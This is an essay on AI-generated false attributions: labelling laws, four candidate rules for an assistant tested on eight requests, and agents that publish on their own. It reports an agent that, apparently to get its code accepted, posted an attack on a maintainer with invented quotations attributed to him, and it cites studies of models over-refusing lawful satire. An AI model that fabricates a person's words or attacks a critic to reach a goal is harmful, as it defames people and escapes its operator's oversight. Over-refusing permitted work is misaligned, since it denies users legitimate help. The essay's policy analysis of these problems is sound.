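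If Ellwood's draft and the fake clipping both came from a model whose provider watermarks its text, both would carry the watermark. The Courier wouldn't have to disclose the draft's origin, because Ellwood and her editor reviewed it and the paper is responsible for it. The resident who posted the clipping probably wouldn't have to disclose its origin either, because the Act places no user duties on people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A company running fake news sites would have to label its articles unless it could show real editorial control, but it is unlikely to label them voluntarily.

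The EU rules therefore help to identify AI text but do not address false bylines. A forged article with a small "AI-generated" notice under Ellwood's name would comply with the disclosure duty and still mislead anyone who assumed she had used the AI.

### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and cover text. CEPA, an American policy institute, notes that they go further than the EU's by requiring visible labels as well as hidden ones. A chatbot's text must carry a notice that AI generated it, and generated files must contain metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploaded files for this metadata and warn users if it is present. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

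A user in China can ask for text without the visible label if he accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a forgery. But readers would still see what looks like an ordinary news clipping, as they would if the user had cropped off the label.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and include information about origin in what their systems generate. According to TechInformed, companies whose systems write text can fall under the law, but its duties cover only images, video and audio. An earlier draft of the act would have required the detection tool to check text too.

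So California's law requires a large provider to mark the picture if the forger has its image generator draw the whole clipping, including the masthead and byline, but it doesn't require any mark if he asks an assistant for the words and lays them out himself.

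## Four rules an assistant could follow, tested on the same requests

Watermarks, signatures and archive searches help only once a false column exists. The company behind an assistant can act earlier, by deciding which texts the assistant should write at all. It could choose one of four simple rules:

- Name ban: the assistant never puts newly written words under the name of a real person or outlet, whatever the label or the reason.
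- User responsibility: the assistant writes whatever the user requests, and the user answers for what happens to it.
- Apparent purpose: the assistant writes the text if the user seems to want it for an honest purpose.
- Finished text: the assistant declines if a stranger who came across the text outside the conversation would take it for the genuine words of someone who didn't write them.

### The case for each rule

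A name ban is the easiest rule to apply because the assistant doesn't have to judge whether a joke is obvious or a user is honest. A forger also gains nothing by lying about why they want the text. The Authors Guild wants AI companies to go further and stop people from using writers' names, or the titles of their works, in prompts without the writers' express permission. Taken literally, that would also stop a student from using a novel's title to ask what it is about.

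In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for strictness by comparing AI systems that pass for people to counterfeit money, which "undermines the trust on which society depends" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons*, 2023). Three years later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus renewed Dennett's call for a ban in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. Dennett was writing about artificial people, but false bylines damage trust in a similar way, because each one readers discover gives them a reason to doubt the genuine ones.

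Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money doesn't quite support a name ban, though. Counterfeiting is a crime because the notes could pass as real, and nobody objects to board-game money. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* describes Dennett as wanting a total ban on counterfeit people. But according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he also wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks, which would make little sense unless some people could lawfully make marked imitations. His argument fits the finished-text rule at least as well as it fits a name ban.

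The argument for user responsibility starts from the assistant's lack of context. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harmful part is on a web page the model doesn't have access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output, though they accept that a few kinds of content justify refusal whatever the context. OpenAI leans the same way in its commitment to let people create with AI without arbitrary restrictions.

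People usually judge by purpose. A print shop will make a mock front page for a customer who is planning a retirement party, but not for one who admits that he wants to frighten the town. Under the other rules, both customers would get the same answer.

The finished-text rule protects the people whom a false attribution misleads, who usually weren't in the conversation. EU law has a similar test for deepfakes. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act's definition covers AI-made images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The maker's motive doesn't matter. The definition leaves out text, so it is a precedent for the test but doesn't cover forged columns.

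### Eight requests

The table shows what an assistant would do if it followed each rule literally.

| Request | Name ban | User responsibility | Apparent purpose | Finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil's spoof of Mara Ellwood for the school magazine, labelled as parody | Refuses | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it, if the joke is plain without the label |
| Ellwood's own column, drafted from her notes | Refuses | Writes it | Writes it, if the user seems to be Ellwood | Refuses, unless the rule exempts consent |
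| A Northport Courier front page as a film prop | Refuses | Writes it | Writes it | Refuses a realistic page |
| A press release with a made-up quotation from a real economist | Refuses the quotation | Writes it | Depends on the user's explanation | Refuses the quotation |
| A classroom debate between two living philosophers | Refuses | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it, if the speeches couldn't pass as real quotations |
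| A literature review with references from memory | Forbids invented references | Writes it, errors included | Writes it, errors included | Forbids invented references |
| A fake Courier clipping for a media-literacy lesson | Refuses | Writes it | Writes it | Refuses a realistic clipping |
| A news summary with quotation marks | Allows only exact quotations | Writes it, errors included | Writes it, errors included | Allows only exact quotations |

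The name ban blocks the spoof, the column, the prop, the debate and the lesson, though all five have honest uses. The user responsibility rule allows every request, even the one for the economist's invented quotation.

### What a name ban would cost

Defenders of a ban can reply that the people whose requests it blocks lose very little. Ellwood can take an unsigned draft and add her own byline to it. The pupil can have the assistant write a mock news report about her, since the ban covers only words presented as hers.

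The reply works for Ellwood. It works less well for the pupil, because much satire depends on hearing the target speak, and a column in which Ellwood pleads for kettle licences is a different joke from a report that she wants them. It works least well for the philosophers' debate, since a debate consists of people speaking.

A ban may also block more than its drafters intended. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can criticise the authorities freely, such as Chile and Britain, and 34% of those about places that punish critics, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the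 permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones.

Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's president, but wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused. Still, the pattern suggests that caution about real people can protect powerful ones from criticism. The flyers and poems were not false attributions, and newer models may behave differently, so the figures indicate a risk but don't measure the effect of a name ban.

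Vague wording makes this worse. The Future of Free Speech assessed six leading AI systems in 2024 and found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions, according to its 2025 report *That Violates My Policies*. In an article published by FIRE, an American free-speech group, the same organisation reports that chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts on lawful but controversial subjects in 2024 and about 25% a year later. A name ban is at least precise. Anthropic's June 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5 is broader and vaguer, since it discourages creative writing about real public figures in general.

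### Leaving it to the user

The user responsibility rule allows all the satire and teaching requests, but it also lets a forger get exactly what he asks for, such as a column under Ellwood's name with the Courier's masthead and last Tuesday's date.

Its defenders would rely on investigation afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes the resulting campaign, while a model usually has to judge one request at a time. Account suspension may also deter some users. This is a good argument where an operator runs dozens of fake news sites. But investigation wouldn't help Ellwood much against a neighbour who asks for one clipping, posts it and never does it again, because his account looks like anyone else's.

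The phishing comparison also fails for a request like the neighbour's, which contains the details that make the clipping false (her name, the masthead and the date). With a phishing email, the model doesn't have the details that make it harmful. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the best place to intervene varies from case to case. An explicit request for a forgery seems a clear case for intervening in the model.

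But a forger who understands this can ask for an unsigned column on water charges and add Ellwood's byline himself. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument then applies in full. No rule applied to a single request can stop him without also stopping people who want to write to their local paper. The name ban and the finished-text rule can only make him do the last step himself.

### Purposes that anyone can claim

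The fake clipping for a lesson and the one for the residents' group may be identical. Under the purpose rule, the forger can get his clipping by saying it is for a class of fourteen-year-olds. The assistant may also refuse an honest teacher who gives no reason.

The press release is harder because press officers often draft a quotation and then ask the person named to approve it. Both an honest press officer and a dishonest one would therefore tell the assistant, "She'll approve it tomorrow."

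Defenders can say that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every liar. Many forgers are careless, and some state their purpose openly, like the operators who told Claude to be an Iranian activist. A false explanation also leaves a record that investigators can use. OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions rests on a similar view.

A company can check some users' purposes outside the conversation. Anthropic already lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could serve film studios and researchers who build fake-news detectors. Those researchers need realistic fakes to test against. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), for example, tests detection on fabricated articles that models wrote in imitation of real ones. But a teacher preparing a lesson for the next day won't apply to a verification programme, so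 she still needs help that the assistant can give at once.

### Text that would fool a stranger

An assistant can apply the finished-text rule without guessing anyone's motives, but it must still predict how readers will take the text. Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* shows how hard that can be. Every two weeks for six months, researchers picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether they believed claims based on them. For eight of the 23 false claims from the satirical site The Babylon Bee, at least 15% of Republicans were certain the claim was true. One of the most widely believed was based on made-up quotations attributed to the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that a claim from The Onion about a White House adviser was true.

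If the rule protected every reader, these results would justify banning most political satire. It has to allow for some readers being mistaken, as the judge did in the case about Alan Clark's spoof diary. The participants also judged bare claims rather than the original articles, so the results partly reflect what happens when people share a joke without its source, and the rule has to cover that situation.

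Critics can then ask which excerpts the assistant must anticipate. Someone could take a believable sentence from any novel, so a rule that covered every possible excerpt would rule out all dialogue for real people. A workable version would cover only the ways people ordinarily share text, such as posting a screenshot or pasting a paragraph. The pupil's spoof would pass that version if its demands are absurd throughout. The philosophers' debate might not, because a good speech in it is meant to sound like its speaker.

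The literal rule also fails to account for consent. It forbids Ellwood's draft because the draft would pass as her genuine words, even though it becomes genuine when she adopts it. An exception for consent would fix this in principle, but the assistant would have to take the user's word that consent was given, and the purpose rule has the same weakness. If the assistant leaves the byline off, Ellwood can add it in a few seconds, and most of the problem is avoided. The draft would still be in her distinctive style, however, which an impostor could also use.

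### Alternatives to refusing

An assistant can often give honest users most of what they want in a form that is less useful to a forger. This changes the balance of benefit and harm more than a better guess about users' intentions would. Much of this disagreement overlooks that option because it assumes the assistant must either write the text as requested or refuse.

Let p be the share of requests that come from forgers, L the loss to an honest user who doesn't get the text, and H the harm that refusing one forger prevents. Refusing does more good than harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

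p > L / (L + H)

Suppose H is 50 times L. Refusing is then worthwhile if more than about 2% of requests come from forgers. If the assistant instead offers an alternative that meets nine-tenths of an honest user's needs, L falls by nine-tenths and the threshold drops to about 0.2%. If four in five refused forgers get the same text elsewhere, H falls by four-fifths and the threshold rises to about 1%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the alternative is no use to the forger. But it shows why offering a decent substitute can justify withholding a realistic clipping even when nearly everyone who asks for one is honest.

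| Alternative | Request it suits | What the user gives up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label inside the text | School spoof, debate | Some of the surprise | Someone edits it out |
| An invented name | Film prop, lesson clipping | A masthead that people recognise | An invented writer can deceive too |
| A paraphrase | Debate, news summary | The sound of the person speaking | It may misstate the person's view |
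| A marked placeholder | Press release | A finished text | The user fills it in without asking |
| A request for the source | News summary, literature review | A little time | The source itself may be wrong |

Labels have some experimental support. The same Ohio State researchers compared ways of flagging false posts and found that marking a story as satire was uniquely effective, since people believed it less and were less likely to share it. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-made content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms labelled only 61% of it and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. Those uploads weren't newspaper columns, but the results are a reason not to rely on labels attached to a text from outside. A line in the middle of the spoof, such as "as the real Mara Ellwood would never put it", would at least stay visible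 in a screenshot of that paragraph.

An invented name suits the film, since audiences accept newspapers that don't exist. If the plot needs the real Courier, the production can ask the paper, whose permission would settle the question of consent. An invented outlet works less well for the lesson, because pupils couldn't search the Courier's archive and find that the article isn't there. The teacher could instead use a known forgery, such as the fake Daily Telegraph headline that Elon Musk amplified, which would give the class a real case to investigate without adding another fake.

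Outside fiction, an invented name can be as deceptive as a borrowed one. The nonexistent "Ervin B. Hoskins" was also published in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, according to Mina. One of the made-up Electronic Frontier Foundation experts in Richman's account was called Sarah Chen, a name many real people share. An assistant that invents a writer should therefore avoid giving the writer a real employer, and should choose a name that a quick search doesn't connect with anyone in the same field.

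The philosophers' debate is better if the assistant paraphrases their arguments. When Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained a model on Dennett's works, it reproduced his style better than his opinions, so a lively scripted debate may teach students positions that neither philosopher holds. The assistant could have two invented speakers defend the published arguments, and note after each speech where the real philosopher makes the point. One commenter on Daily Nous imagined someone telling Dennett that it is useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real. That may be true in a classroom, because the students know what they are using. Invented speakers keep most of that benefit even if a page of the script circulates outside the class.

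For the press release, the assistant can write everything except the quotation and leave a marked gap: "[Quotation from the economist on how flat charges affect pensioners. She must supply or approve the wording.]" An honest press officer loses little, because he has to contact her anyway. If he wants to suggest a sentence, the assistant can draft it in a separate email asking for her approval. A dishonest press officer could still copy that sentence into the release, but he couldn't later claim he thought the words were hers, because he took them from an email asking her to approve them.

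A user can give any reason for wanting a quotation, but if the assistant asks for the source and he pastes in the interview, it can check the quotation against the text. The interview could be forged, so the answer should credit the text he supplied and not imply that the assistant confirmed it was authentic.

### Invented sources need no balancing

Refusing most of the eight requests would deny someone an imitation they want. Invented references are different, because a student who requests a literature review wants works that exist. A novelist or a software tester may openly ask for imaginary references, but that is a request for fiction. In a review, an article that nobody wrote helps neither honest readers nor the scholar whose name is on it.

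User responsibility is a poor rule for these cases because it holds the student responsible for an error he didn't request and may not be able to see, when the company that built the assistant could much more easily prevent it. The purpose rule also fails, because the student's honest purpose gives the assistant no reason to hold back.

The assistant should look up each reference before including it. If it can't search, it can describe the line of research, suggest search terms and separately list any titles it is unsure of as leads to check. The student will lose a few correct references that way, but he would have had to check the list anyway.

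An assistant can also be too cautious. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gave models Wikipedia text and asked them to repeat it. GPT-5 sometimes declined, inconsistently, because it couldn't verify the text's claims about real people. This confuses copying a claim with vouching for it. If a user supplies an article and wants a summary with quotations, the assistant can quote the article exactly and credit it, whether or not the quoted claims are true. Dropping every quotation because nobody has confirmed the facts would give readers a less accurate account of what people said.

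### Agents that publish by themselves

All four rules assume that someone reads the text before it reaches the public. An agent, which is an assistant that can take actions such as posting to a website, may publish text that no one has read.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires that a human who understands the code be involved. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that a post accusing him of prejudice then appeared on the agent's website. The post included imagined thoughts of his in quotation marks, including "If an AI can do this, what's my value?"

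A careful reader would see that the writer was guessing at Shambaugh's thoughts. Shambaugh worried about less careful readers, including other AI systems, and wondered what would happen if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his application.

It is unclear how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh thought that, more than likely, no human had told it to write the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautioned that a person pretending to be an AI could have written the post. The Shamblog later announced that the agent's operator had come forward.

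Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story and attributed further sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of a direct quotation. The site retracted the article and apologised to Shambaugh. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Edwards lost his job.

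Twice within days, Shambaugh was credited with words he hadn't said, and human involvement didn't prevent the second case. Rosenbaum's editors also missed false quotations. But at Ars Technica, Shambaugh could complain to an editor who had the power to withdraw the article. At first he had no such person to contact about the agent, and he notes that no central company could shut it down, because such agents run on free software on people's own computers.

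User responsibility is weakest here, because the operator may not know that the post exists. The purpose rule doesn't help much either, because an operator may give an agent an innocent goal, such as getting code accepted, and the agent may then write an attack on a critic to achieve it. The name ban and the finished-text rule still work, since software can apply both to the text just before publication. Neither would have blocked the whole post about Shambaugh, because most of it was the agent's own opinion under its own name. But a strict check on quotation marks would have caught the imagined thoughts.

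Agents also can't rely on other AI systems to catch their mistakes. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 refused three times, and the other eight never refused. The researchers then measured how often models recommended something that didn't exist.

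| Model | Recommended it from earlier evidence | Recommended it after searching again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 72.6% |

Searching again helped only slightly. These tests involved nonexistent things, not forged bylines, but an agent that accepts those may well accept a forged byline too.

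An agent's maker could build in quotation matching, hold back the posts that fail, and have a person review only those. If an agent writes 200 posts a day and one in twenty fails, the operator has a manageable ten to review. Posts that nobody reviews in time should stay unpublished, because publishing them automatically after a deadline would put false quotations online when the operator is too busy to check.
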